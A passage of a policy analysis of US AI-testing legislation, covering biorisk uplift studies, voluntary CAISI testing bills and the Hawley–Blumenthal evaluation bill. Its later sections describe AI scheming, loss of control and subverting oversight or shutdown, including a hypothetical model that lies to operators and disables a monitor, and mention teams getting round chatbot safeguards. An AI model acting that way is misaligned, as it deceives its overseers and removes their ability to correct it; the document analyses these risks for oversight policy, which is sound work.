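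The Romney group left out testimony that would have helped its case. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), given to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, contains the clearest statement of the forecast. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said the company had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the difficult steps in causing biological harm that nobody could find on Google or in a textbook. He said the models of July 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". A straightforward extrapolation, he said, suggested a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

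Amodei offered senators private briefings but gave no scores in public, so outsiders could not check the extrapolation. Gryphon was red-teaming Anthropic's models during the same months, so Amodei's testimony and Casagrande's statement probably describe some of the same research and should not count as two independent findings.

He then recommended a law requiring new models to pass safety tests during development and before release, even if that slowed the industry substantially. He also told the senators that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and that they should fund research on measurement, with NIST as the natural agency to oversee it. Anthropic sells the kind of product he was describing, and costly testing might suit large developers better than small ones. But the rules he asked for could also delay his own company's releases.

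The senators also left out a well-known 2022 study. A company that used AI to design drugs, working with a Swiss government-backed initiative on weapons protection, changed its model to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The model proposed about 40,000 in under six hours, including both known chemical warfare agents and new molecules.

Advocates sometimes overstated this result. In a Future of Life Institute brief for policymakers, *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, Chaudhry and Klein (2024) wrote that the software had found 40,000 toxins and that such systems could generate thousands of novel chemical weapons. But the company's model only predicted toxicity. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer-drug research, points out that nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The experiment showed how easily someone could redirect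 a design tool, but anyone wanting a weapon would still have to make the substance.

The study would also have been poor support for the Romney framework, because neither the framework nor the bill would have covered the model it used. According to Chaudhry and Klein, the software ran on a 2015 Mac, and a model like that uses far fewer than 10^26 operations.

At the forum where Casagrande spoke, the senators' colleagues heard the opposite view from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor. Ng (2023) called fears of an AI catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. The Romney letter footnotes Casagrande's statement but not Ng's.

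### The comparisons of early 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), published by RAND in January 2024, gives the final results of the experiment that Alstott had declined to discuss. Walsh (2024) describes the design in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. RAND recruited 15 teams of three people and asked each team to plan a biological attack with one of four goals. All the teams could use the internet. For each goal, one team also had a chatbot and another had a different one. Experts then scored the plans.

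The chatbots made no statistically significant difference to the scores, and the experts did not think any of the plans were likely to succeed. RAND says in its abstract that the existing generation of models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. With so few teams, ordinary differences between three-person teams could easily have hidden a modest benefit. RAND went further in its press statement, saying that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thought this might overstate the result, since RAND had studied only the writing of plans.

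Partway through the study, RAND's researchers noticed that some teams were struggling to get round the chatbots' safeguards, so they added a team with long experience of language models. Its average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. RAND concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether the team had a chatbot. That may be right, as the new team was also good at reading scientific papers, but skilled users may also have got much more out of the models than beginners did. The study had only one such team, which is too few to tell which explanation is correct.

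OpenAI ran its own study with GPT-4 at about the same time. Participants worked alone to find the key information for a single scenario, and one or two experts could grade all 100 responses. The company reported "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for the correct steps that followed, so the scoring could have hidden partial help from the chatbot.

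Critics objected more to the statistics. When researchers test many outcomes, some will look significant by chance. If a study has ten independent outcomes and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A common remedy is to divide the 5% by ten and require each result to pass a 0.5% threshold. This makes false alarms rarer but real effects harder to detect. According to Walsh, OpenAI's results would have been statistically significant had it not made this kind of correction. Such strictness is sensible when a drug company wants to prove that a pill works, but it is less clearly right when missing a real effect means releasing a dangerous product.

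The two experiments weaken any claim that the chatbots of 2023 had already made biological attacks much easier. They don't show that the chatbots gave no help, and their results don't cover the next generation of models. The senators' letter mentions neither experiment. According to its footnotes, staff last looked up RAND's preliminary report on 18 December 2023, a month before the final one came out. They dated most of their other web sources to February 2024, so they had time to notice the update. Chaudhry and Klein, writing on 27 February, also cited RAND's preliminary report rather than the final one, as one of several experiments showing that people could exploit language models for hazardous information.

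### From a possible danger to a present duty

The early 2024 results were not a serious problem for the senators, because they had not claimed that current models were too dangerous to sell. Reed's office had said that the framework applied only to models that did not yet exist, and the phrase "could one day" appears throughout the bill and both press releases. The senators argued that models were improving quickly and already contained some dangerous knowledge, and that Congress works slowly, so it should set up the tests before a model appeared that would fail them.

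Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argued, in a report that Roll Call quoted, that waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly mean regulating too late. He wrote that AI advances faster than policy, that nobody can reliably predict how capable a new system will be at a particular task, and that models spread quickly once they exist.

This is a reasonable argument for tests, because a test is useful when nobody knows the answer. It is a weaker argument for heavy restrictions, which would be a needless burden if the danger never came. A September 2024 essay from the Carnegie Endowment offers a way to separate the two. Its author accepted that even the best models were not yet capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and proposed "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model can walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, then the developer must have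 strong safeguards in place, or delay. People who think the danger is close and people who think it is decades away can both accept such a rule, since developers would do little more than run tests if the danger were decades away.

The December bill roughly follows this pattern, with a test for every covered model and a ban only if the developer had not sufficiently reduced the risks. A model like the chatbots in the RAND experiment would probably have passed a test against the bill's baseline. The April framework is harder to defend on the same evidence because it required a licence even for a model with little dangerous capability.

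The weak results of early 2024 raise a harder problem for both proposals. If trained researchers could not tell, from 15 teams with and without chatbots, whether the chatbots helped, officials might have struggled to tell whether a new model crossed the line. The Carnegie Endowment essay describes the experiment that would answer the question. Determined people with no relevant expertise would get basic equipment, some money and the model, and try to produce and release an actual weapon, while a control group tried without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, and a safer version, in which volunteers do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, is slow and expensive, so developers mostly ask models questions about biology and chemistry.

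Because such questions are easier than the real task, a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a good adviser to a weapon-maker, and the developer can clear it. A high score is harder to interpret, since the model might be dangerous or might only be good at exams. The tests therefore worked reasonably well only while models were failing them.

### What happened to the forecast

The two to three years Amodei gave ended between July 2025 and July 2026. By then, the biggest developers no longer declared their best models to be below the risk levels that require extra safeguards. Anthropic had promised in its safety policy to apply stricter protections, called ASL-3, to any model that could substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe. It first applied them in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as having high capability in biology,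 which triggers extra safeguards under its own policy.

Anthropic and OpenAI both called their ratings precautions. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that its model had reached the threshold, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that its agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Such ratings are to be expected once models start to do well on tests that can rule out a danger but cannot confirm one, because the companies can no longer point to poor results as reassurance. A company can make this decision without knowing how many more people could now make a weapon.

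In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded from a set of examples that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. A year earlier, Mouton and colleagues, also at RAND, had compared teams with and without a chatbot and been unable to measure any change in risk. Both findings can be correct, since the models had improved in between, but the methods also differ, because Brent and McKelvey argued from what the models could do. They called for benchmarks built around the tasks on which a weapon-maker's success depends, and warned that broader measures might also be necessary.

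The senators' forecast has held up, partly because it was modest. They said only that advanced AI could one day enable or assist in developing weapons, and developers now take that possibility seriously enough to restrict their products. Amodei made the bolder prediction that models without safeguards would supply every missing piece. Neither the company ratings nor RAND's examples establish that. A novice with excellent advice still has to obtain materials and carry out the laboratory work, and a model's good answers don't prove that the novice could do either. The absence of a known attack would not refute Amodei's prediction, because it assumed developers would do nothing, and they have since added safeguards.

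In 2023, Murdick wanted Congress to deal first with access to materials, which a testing law for AI models would not address. In December 2025, Pannu (2025) was still asking Congress to pass a law on gene synthesis in testimony to the House on AI and biology.

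## Which bills would build federal testing without compelling it?

While the Romney group worked on how to license or block dangerous models, other senators wrote four bills that would improve the government's tests but let developers decline them. Unlike the Romney bill, all four passed committee in 2024. The full Senate never voted on any of them, and they lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Three have successors in the current Congress. In June 2026, two House members used some of the same language in a much larger draft that also required audits.

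### Testbeds at the national laboratories

Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced the *TEST AI Act of 2023* in the U.S. Senate that October with one Democratic and three Republican cosponsors. NIST already had a legal duty to set up testbeds, which are facilities or simulated environments where people can run repeatable tests on a system. The bill would have made NIST share that work with the Energy Department and its national laboratories.

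The two departments would have studied how people misuse AI systems, what makes the systems fail, and how to build safeguards. They could have used a classified testbed where necessary, particularly for risks involving weapons of mass destruction. Secrecy makes sense for those tests because a good set of test questions about building a nuclear weapon could help someone build one. But the bill provided no money and gave officials no right to obtain a company's model. Officials could have tested systems that agencies used, systems on the market, and any that developers chose to share.

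The Commerce Committee rewrote the bill as a seven-year pilot, according to the advocacy group Encode AI, and reported it to the Senate on 17 December 2024. The Lobby News' *TEST AI Act of 2024* records no floor vote. Luján introduced a new version in May 2025. By then John Thune, a cosponsor of the first version, was majority leader and could have given it floor time. In August 2026, however, Steptoe still listed the bill only as introduced.

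Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a U.S. Senate bill, set out a plan for the department to use AI in its own scientific and security work, and the plan included testbeds. The Energy and Natural Resources Committee reported the bill on 21 November 2024. Its definition of "frontier AI" includes models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones, and any model with more than a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The first criterion would be unworkable in a law with fines, since a model might stop qualifying as soon as it existed, but it did little harm in a research bill. Hawley and Blumenthal later chose the same department to run their compulsory programme, as FedScoop reported in *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*.

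### Writing CAISI into law

No law requires CAISI to exist, so a future commerce secretary could close it. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, have tried twice to establish it by law.

Their first attempt was the Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024, which would have authorised the body then called the US AI Safety Institute. The institute would have written voluntary standards and run a test programme for companies that sell foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products. The Commerce Committee approved the bill that July along with nine other AI bills. According to Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), too little of the session remained to pass them, and Schumer presumably hoped to attach AI provisions to a must-pass year-end bill. Schumer had by then become a cosponsor of the Future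 of AI Innovation Act. The bill's official record, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), ends on 18 December, the day before Romney introduced his bill.

Young and Cantwell tried again on 26 February 2026 with S. 3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). CAISI's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. It would have 17 functions, from supporting red teaming to compiling a list of occupations that need more training. The bill explicitly gives the director no new enforcement authority.

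Most of the testing would take place in a joint programme of NIST and the Energy Department, starting within a year. Officials would give priority to several dangers:

- models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own
- security flaws in AI software
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- threats to energy supplies and other critical infrastructure

They could add tests for any other capability they considered necessary, including whether a model could deceive its operators. The Romney bill barred officials from requiring a test for deception. They would also have to consider whether their tests suit models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Many of these models would have fallen below the Romney bill's compute threshold.

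The voluntary bill, S. 3952, is therefore broader than the compulsory one and has no compute threshold. A bill can more easily be broad when nobody has to comply, because Congress doesn't have to settle which dangers justify compulsory testing or which companies must undergo it.

The bill would give developers the opportunity to test their models without requiring them to disclose anything. A developer that took part could mark what it submitted as confidential. Only the company and NIST could then see the material, and nobody could obtain it through a freedom of information request. Read literally, that rule would keep the material from the Energy Department, which would be running half of the programme. The bill also leaves unclear whether the government's own test results count as the company's confidential material. If they do, officials who found a dangerous model could tell other agencies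 about it only in aggregated figures with the names removed.

Within three years of the programme's start, the two departments would evaluate how well it had encouraged partnerships and how much it had increased the use of AI. The bill would not require them to measure how many dangerous capabilities the tests had found or missed. The programme would end seven years after the bill became law.

S. 3952 would authorise no money for this work. The national laboratories would charge for their computers and staff unless officials waived the payment, and the Commerce Department could not draw on the Energy Department's budget. NIST could hire 30 technical experts under special rules, up from 15. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported the bill while noting that NIST lacks resources, according to *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a set of endorsements published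 by Senator Todd Young's office. The bill would leave that problem to the committees that write the annual spending bills.

The bill went to the Commerce Committee. Modern Action, a site that helps people write to Congress about bills, lists an order for a corrected printing as the latest step.

### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed funding for CAISI in a discussion draft of 4 June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would authorise $100 million a year for three years. Each year's amount is twice the total the Romney bill authorised for its office. CAISI could also charge fees to large developers and pay experts salaries as high as the vice president's.

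CAISI would evaluate American models and those of foreign competitors. The draft contains S. 3952's voluntary test programme in almost the same words. It would also bar federal, state and local governments from using information a company shares with CAISI to regulate the activity that information concerns. A company would then have less reason to hide a weakness from the testers, but officials who discovered a serious danger this way could not base a rule on what the company had told them.

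CAISI's other main job under the draft would be to license private auditors. A 2024 Senate bill, John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito's VET AI Act, also relied on auditors but made using them voluntary. It would have NIST write guidelines for companies that check their own systems and for outside evaluators. The government would test nothing itself. The bill passed the Commerce Committee, and its sponsors reintroduced it on 1 August 2025, according to MeriTalk. In *Capito, Hickenlooper Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Boost AI Standards, Create Guidelines*, Capito's office quotes her praising a "voluntary set of guidelines" that would help the systems "that choose to adopt them". A company that exaggerates its safety work is unlikely to choose a strict auditor unless its customers or insurers insist.

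Section 112 of Obernolte and Trahan's U.S. House draft would require audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, in the previous year. Each would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment and again every six months. The auditor could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would report to CAISI on whether the company was keeping catastrophic risks acceptably low. Under the draft, risks are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh them. Catastrophic risks include a model escaping its developer's control, if that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

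A developer that refused to hire an auditor or withheld records would face penalties of up to $1 million a day. A developer that received a bad report could still release its model. It would have to tell CAISI what it had done about the auditor's recommendations, but the draft lists no specific penalty for not acting on them. The developer would risk a fine for breaking its own published safety framework, which the draft requires it to follow.

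Section 112 would require large developers to undergo audits. An auditor would examine a company's policies and monitoring as well as its models, using benchmarks and methods that CAISI had approved. The section expires three years after enactment, and the first audit could come as late as the end of the first year, which would leave time for only four or five rounds.

The drafting also needed more work. CAISI is supposed to refer problems found in audits to the attorney general, but a developer might argue that the ban on regulatory use covers the papers it sends CAISI after an audit. Obernolte and Trahan had released the text for comment before introducing it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action on AI, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.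 ArentFox Schiff, a law firm, reported in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee. The two representatives later introduced the FRONTIER Act.

### How the sponsors made their case

Young and Cantwell argued for their bill mainly as a way to compete with other countries. In *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, Young spoke of keeping "American leadership in the global race to advance AI", and Cantwell spoke of innovation and competitiveness. According to the announcement, the bill also reflects President Trump's AI Action Plan. Neither the announcement nor the bill cites a test in which a model did something dangerous.

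The sponsors were already making this argument in 2024, when Biden was president and the bill was about a "safety institute", so they had not invented it to please Trump. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI* shows them using nearly the same words about a global race.

The other sponsors varied in how much they said about risk. Luján came closest to describing a danger, warning in 2025 of "inaccurate or biased data" and of attacks and misuse by adversaries, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Looks to Improve AI Testing*. These are kinds of failure rather than particular findings. In 2023 his cosponsor Marsha Blackburn wanted to make federal agencies' AI more trustworthy and to train more people to work with it, according to Luján's office. Luján, Blackburn and two other sponsors had founded a Senate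 caucus for the national laboratories earlier that year, and two of the largest laboratories are in Luján's state. Murkowski hoped AI would help with scientific research and with permits for energy and mining projects, according to her office's *Murkowski, Manchin Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Department of Energy AI Research* (2024).

Senator John Hickenlooper's office, in *Auditors would verify risk management claims of AI companies*, presented the VET AI Act as a way to check what companies say about their own safety work. That implies a company's word is not enough, which is also a reason for compulsory audits. Obernolte and Trahan did propose compulsory audits, but they stressed national uniformity. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists uniformity and the preemption of state laws among the main reasons given in their joint op-ed. The finding attached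 to the draft's preemption section concerns economic significance and international competitiveness.

### What a mandate has to prove

The sponsors of the voluntary bills had little need for alarming test results. If CAISI offers a good test and a developer takes it, both learn something about the model. If the model proves harmless, the public has paid for a test and the developer has volunteered some time. A senator can defend such a programme by arguing that measurement is useful, without showing that any model is dangerous or any company careless.

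A law that makes testing mandatory needs more justification than one that keeps it voluntary. Its sponsors should show that the danger is serious and that companies' own tests and the tests they let CAISI run leave too much of it undiscovered or unreported. A frightening result in a system card supports the first point but can weaken the second, because the developer found and published the problem. Better evidence for a mandate would be a fault that government testers found after the developer missed it, or a developer's refusal to share a risky model.

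A voluntary programme could supply the first kind of evidence, but S. 3952's confidentiality rules would make it hard for that evidence to reach Congress. The House draft would require CAISI's director to report to Congress by January 2028 on gaps in the centre's legal powers, drawing on incident reports and the compulsory audits. Without compulsory audits or reports, officials would know least about the developers that chose not to take part.

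## What would the Hawley–Blumenthal bill require?

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on 29 September 2025. It would require developers of models above a compute threshold to join a testing programme at the Energy Department and give officials whatever they needed to run it, including the model weights. Developers that refused could not release their models. The bill sets no standard that a model has to meet, so a developer that cooperated could release its model even after very poor results.

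### The 2023 framework

In September 2023, when Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology and Hawley was its senior Republican, the two senators published a framework for a future AI law that went well beyond this bill. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, lists the framework's five parts: a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

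The framework would have required companies to get a licence to develop "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, according to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023). An oversight body could have audited applicants. People could also have sued AI companies for violating their privacy or civil rights, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*. Blumenthal called the framework "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" and hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

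S. 2938 came almost two years after that deadline and omitted the licence. It also would not cover GPT-4, the framework's own example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of the bill's threshold. Facial recognition systems need far fewer operations to train.

### Who would have to take part

The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Such a resolution has to pass both chambers and go to the president, so changing the definition would be about as hard as passing a new law.

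Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* gives the usual argument for a computing-power threshold, which is that officials can observe computing power more easily than ability, and the two tend to rise together. The article adds that a fixed threshold can miss dangerous models, especially as training methods improve, and suggests that the senators included the redefinition clause for this reason.

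The clause looks too slow to keep up with improvements in efficiency. At the rate MIRI had cited to Romney's office, a developer at the end of the programme's seven years could match a model that was at the threshold in the first year while using about 1,400 times less computing power. The definition also doesn't make clear whether it covers a small model trained on the outputs of a large one. The small model may be nearly as capable, and whether it counts depends on which model's computing power officials include. An advantage of the threshold is that a company can work out before training whether the law will apply, which it couldn't do if the law relied on a test of ability.

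The bill defines a developer as any person who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The senators did not say how much change is substantial. The definition has no minimum company size, whereas the audits in Obernolte and Trahan's House draft would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A ten-person start-up that downloads an open model above the threshold and retrains it heavily for legal work would probably be a developer, with the same duties as the company that built the model.

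Anyone who takes steps to start a training run for such a system is also a developer, and developers must answer the secretary's requests whether or not they have released anything. The secretary could therefore arguably ask about a model still in training or in internal use, though the company might object that an unfinished model has not yet used 10^26 operations. Officials would first have to find out that the model existed, because the bill doesn't require developers to disclose their plans before they train a model or use it inside the company. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) otherwise praises the bill but says it should require this disclosure, since a sufficiently advanced system could be dangerous without ever being sold.

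### Incidents, loss of control and scheming

The tests would estimate how likely each model is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". Under the bill, these incidents include loss-of-control scenarios, scheming, a risk that an adversary turns the system into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Attempts at any of these also count.

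The biggest change from the Romney bill is that S. 2938 requires tests for loss of control and scheming. By 2025 developers and outside testers had published examples of both. But the bill does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which were the Romney bill's main subject. Officials could test for them under the weaponization clause, which lists foreign adversaries, foreign terrorist organisations and any other adversary of the US government. That clause is harder to apply to a lone attacker who has no quarrel with the government.

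There are seven kinds of loss of control. A system might:

- disobey its instructions or programming
- break rules that its designers or operators set
- change its operating rules or safety constraints without permission
- work outside its intended scope
- pursue goals that its designers or operators did not intend
- subvert oversight or shutdown
- otherwise behave unpredictably in a way that harms humanity

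Only the last item mentions harm. Under a literal reading, operators have lost control of a chatbot if they ask it for a 100-word summary and it writes 120 words.

The bill defines scheming as behaviour meant to deceive human designers or operators, for example by hiding the system's "true capabilities and objectives". Scheming is hard to measure because a tester who gets a wrong answer has to decide whether the model was mistaken or deceptive. To show that a model was hiding an ability, the tester also needs separate evidence that it has the ability.

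In S. 2938, such loose definitions mainly affect what the testers measure, and they make the measurements less useful. In a licensing law they would be a serious fault, because officials could find grounds to block almost any model. If every small act of disobedience counts as an incident, nearly every model will eventually have one, and Congress will learn little from a table in which they all score close to 100%. The department could avoid this by grading incidents by severity and reporting each kind separately, but the bill leaves that to its judgement.

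In the economic category, no pre-release test of a single model can show whether it will erode healthy labour markets, because that depends on how many employers buy it and how they use it. The department would need economists to monitor the market, which is useful but is not model testing.

The government would also need reports of incidents that happen after release, but the bill does not require anyone to file them. Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quoted in Biometric Update, has argued that testing before deployment is not enough and that lawmakers should combine it with adverse event reporting. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from 2026, counts a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls as a critical safety incident, unless it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception. The Hawley–Blumenthal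 bill (S. 2938) has no such exception and could hardly work with one, because its data would come from tests.

### What officials could demand

Section 4 gives developers two duties. They must participate in the programme, and on request they must give the secretary the materials and information necessary to carry it out. These may include:

- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
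- its weights
- its "interface engine or other implementation"
- details of its training and design

"Interface engine" is not a standard term. The drafters may have meant an inference engine, the software that runs a trained model.

Sen. Josh Hawley's office said in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) that developers would have to submit product information before deploying new technology. MIRI similarly described disclosure of essentially everything about a system before its release. But the bill would require developers to give the department materials only "on request" from the secretary, so an overworked or uninterested department could let a model go on sale without seeing any of its code.

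If officials did ask for a model's weights, they would get much more access than under the Romney bill, which would have had developers run the government's test on their own systems. With the weights, testers can remove the safeguards by training the model further. They can also run it on a classified network with questions that no company employee may see, and repeat a test as often as they like without the developer watching. It is hard to see how else the government could test a model thoroughly on questions about nuclear weapons.

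The weights are also what a foreign spy would most want to steal. The fullest criticism on this point concerns a copy of the programme that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, put into a discussion draft released in March 2026. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* shows that Title VI has the same duties to participate and to provide information, and the same ban on deployment. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, replied in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) that weights compress billions of dollars of research into a file that fits on a thumb drive, and that each extra copy of the weights gives attackers another target.

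The think tank also reviewed the Energy Department's security record. Attackers got into its systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014. In 2020 Russian intelligence compromised business networks at the department and at its nuclear weapons agency. In July 2025 foreign hackers breached the Kansas City plant that produces about 80% of the non-nuclear components of American nuclear weapons.

The risk that model weights could be stolen from the department is the strongest objection to the bill's drafting. The department could reduce that risk by testing models on isolated machines, since the Russian hackers in 2020 reached business networks. It could also send staff to the developer's premises and never take a copy, because the bill says only that a request "may include" weights. The weights are already at some risk with the companies, whose security sometimes falls short, as the Foundation for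 American Innovation concedes. But the bill requires neither precaution, sets no security standard for the department, and drops the Romney bill's requirement that developers protect their weights.

Coyle (2025), in *S 2938 Introduced*, worries that nothing in the bill stops the department from sharing what it receives, either on its own initiative or in response to a freedom of information request. The Freedom of Information Act already exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so a competitor could not get a model just by requesting it. Sharing between agencies is the more realistic concern. Young and Cantwell's bill for voluntary testing, S. 3952, restricts sharing too much.

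### Eight tasks and no new money

The secretary would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme, half the time the Romney bill allowed for its office. It would have eight tasks:

- offer standardised and classified tests, and collect data on the likelihood of adverse incidents for each model
- attack the models with jailbreaks at least as good as those expected in the real world, using red teams as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies
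- where feasible, arrange classified assessments by independent outsiders, and blind evaluations
- give each participant a formal report on the risks and safety measures identified
- recommend ways to contain a dangerous system, plan for emergencies and reduce risks
- provide evidence for future standards and regulations
- help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, escape human control or threaten humanity's existence
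- propose options for government oversight, possibly including nationalization, if superintelligence seems likely to arise

Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight, then update it at least once a year. It would include a summary of the test results, an outline of ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically, and advice on whether the work needs a new agency or more funding.

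If the programme opens on day 90, officials would have only 270 days to obtain the models, test them and design a national system of regulation. They would have to use existing budgets because the bill provides no new money, whereas the Romney bill authorised $50 million. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the copy in Blackburn's draft an unfunded mandate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* says the Department of Energy has lost a large number of staff, largely through the Trump administration's deferred resignation offer.

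Biometric Update points out that the department runs some of the world's most capable supercomputers and has long experience of national security research. Most scientists at the national laboratories work for the contractors that operate them, so the federal resignations affected them less directly, but someone would still have to pay for their time. Without extra money, the secretary would probably test a few models and take the rest on trust.

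The Foundation for American Innovation would rather leave the work to CAISI, which already has relationships with both the developers and the national laboratories. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, includes an endorsement that says the Energy Department urgently needs a stronger ability to test the most advanced systems for strategic risks. The endorsement also welcomes the draft act's permanent authorisation of CAISI. The department and CAISI could sensibly divide the work, with the laboratories running the classified tests. But S. 2938 does not mention CAISI, so a developer might have to prepare the same model for two sets of government testers.

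Officials would give their formal report to the developer and their summary to Congress. No clause requires anyone to publish results, although Blumenthal said the bill would provide "the public with the information necessary to benefit from AI promises". Classified tests make some secrecy unavoidable, but the senators could still have required a public summary.

The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the duties on developers have no end date. Read literally, the bill would still require developers to participate in the programme after it had closed, or stop selling their models. The duties would also apply from the day of enactment, up to 90 days before there was a programme to join. A court would be unlikely to fine a company for not joining a programme that did not exist, and one more sentence in the bill would have settled both points.

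### No pass mark

No person may deploy an advanced system for use in commerce unless "that person is in compliance with" the duties to participate and to supply materials. The developer must meet these duties, but the bill sets no score for the model to reach and gives the secretary no power to reject it.

Under the bill, a company could release a model if it gave the department everything it asked for, whatever the tests found. If the model lied to its operators, disabled a monitoring tool and gave good advice on attacking a power grid during testing, the department would describe this in its formal report, but the company could put the model on sale the next morning without fixing anything. A company that refused to hand over its training data because it considered the data a trade secret could not release its model, even if the model did nothing alarming. Officials who wanted to stop the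 dangerous model would have to find a power in some other law, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it used export controls against Anthropic.

The bill contains no safety criteria and no procedure for clearing a product, but several press accounts described a stricter bill. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* wrote that a model could not go on sale until it met "required safety criteria", and that the fine would apply to each day it operated without government clearance. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) referred to testing and approval before deployment. FedScoop wrote that systems would be sidelined until the developer showed that its product complied. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), the first report, was more accurate in saying that developers could not deploy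 until they complied with the programme's requirements. MeriTalk was also more accurate, describing the fine as a penalty for failing to participate and submit information.

The bill does not fix when tests take place, and it says only that the programme will "offer" them. A developer that had joined the programme and answered every request could therefore argue that it was free to release a model before testing started. Supporters have described the bill as slightly stronger than its text. *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, MacKenzie's statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a duty to submit systems for testing before deployment, which was surely the intention.

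The department might take a different view, since the bill does not define "participate". Officials could decide that a developer has not participated until it has completed every test, and they have no deadline for finishing. The Romney bill, by contrast, gave its reviewers 90 days from accepting a notice. A secretary who disliked a model could keep asking for more materials or schedule another round of red teaming. The company could sue, since the secretary may demand only what is necessary for the programme, but its launch would be on hold during the case.

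Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted by Reason, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". This is wrong as a description of the legal powers but plausible as a prediction of how a determined official might use them. Coyle says, more exactly, that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight of developers, but that the compulsory disclosures and the penalty amount to regulation in practice and would grow into open regulation. A list of what participation involves and a time limit on testing would answer much of this objection.

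The bill keeps the licence the senators wanted in 2023, but as a subject for the secretary's plan, which "shall" recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures informed by the test data. MIRI treats these as optional, but taken literally, the wording obliges the secretary to recommend some form of licensing even if the tests find very little. That is hard to reconcile with the bill's stated purpose of basing regulation on empirical testing. The recommendation would have no force until Congress passed another law.

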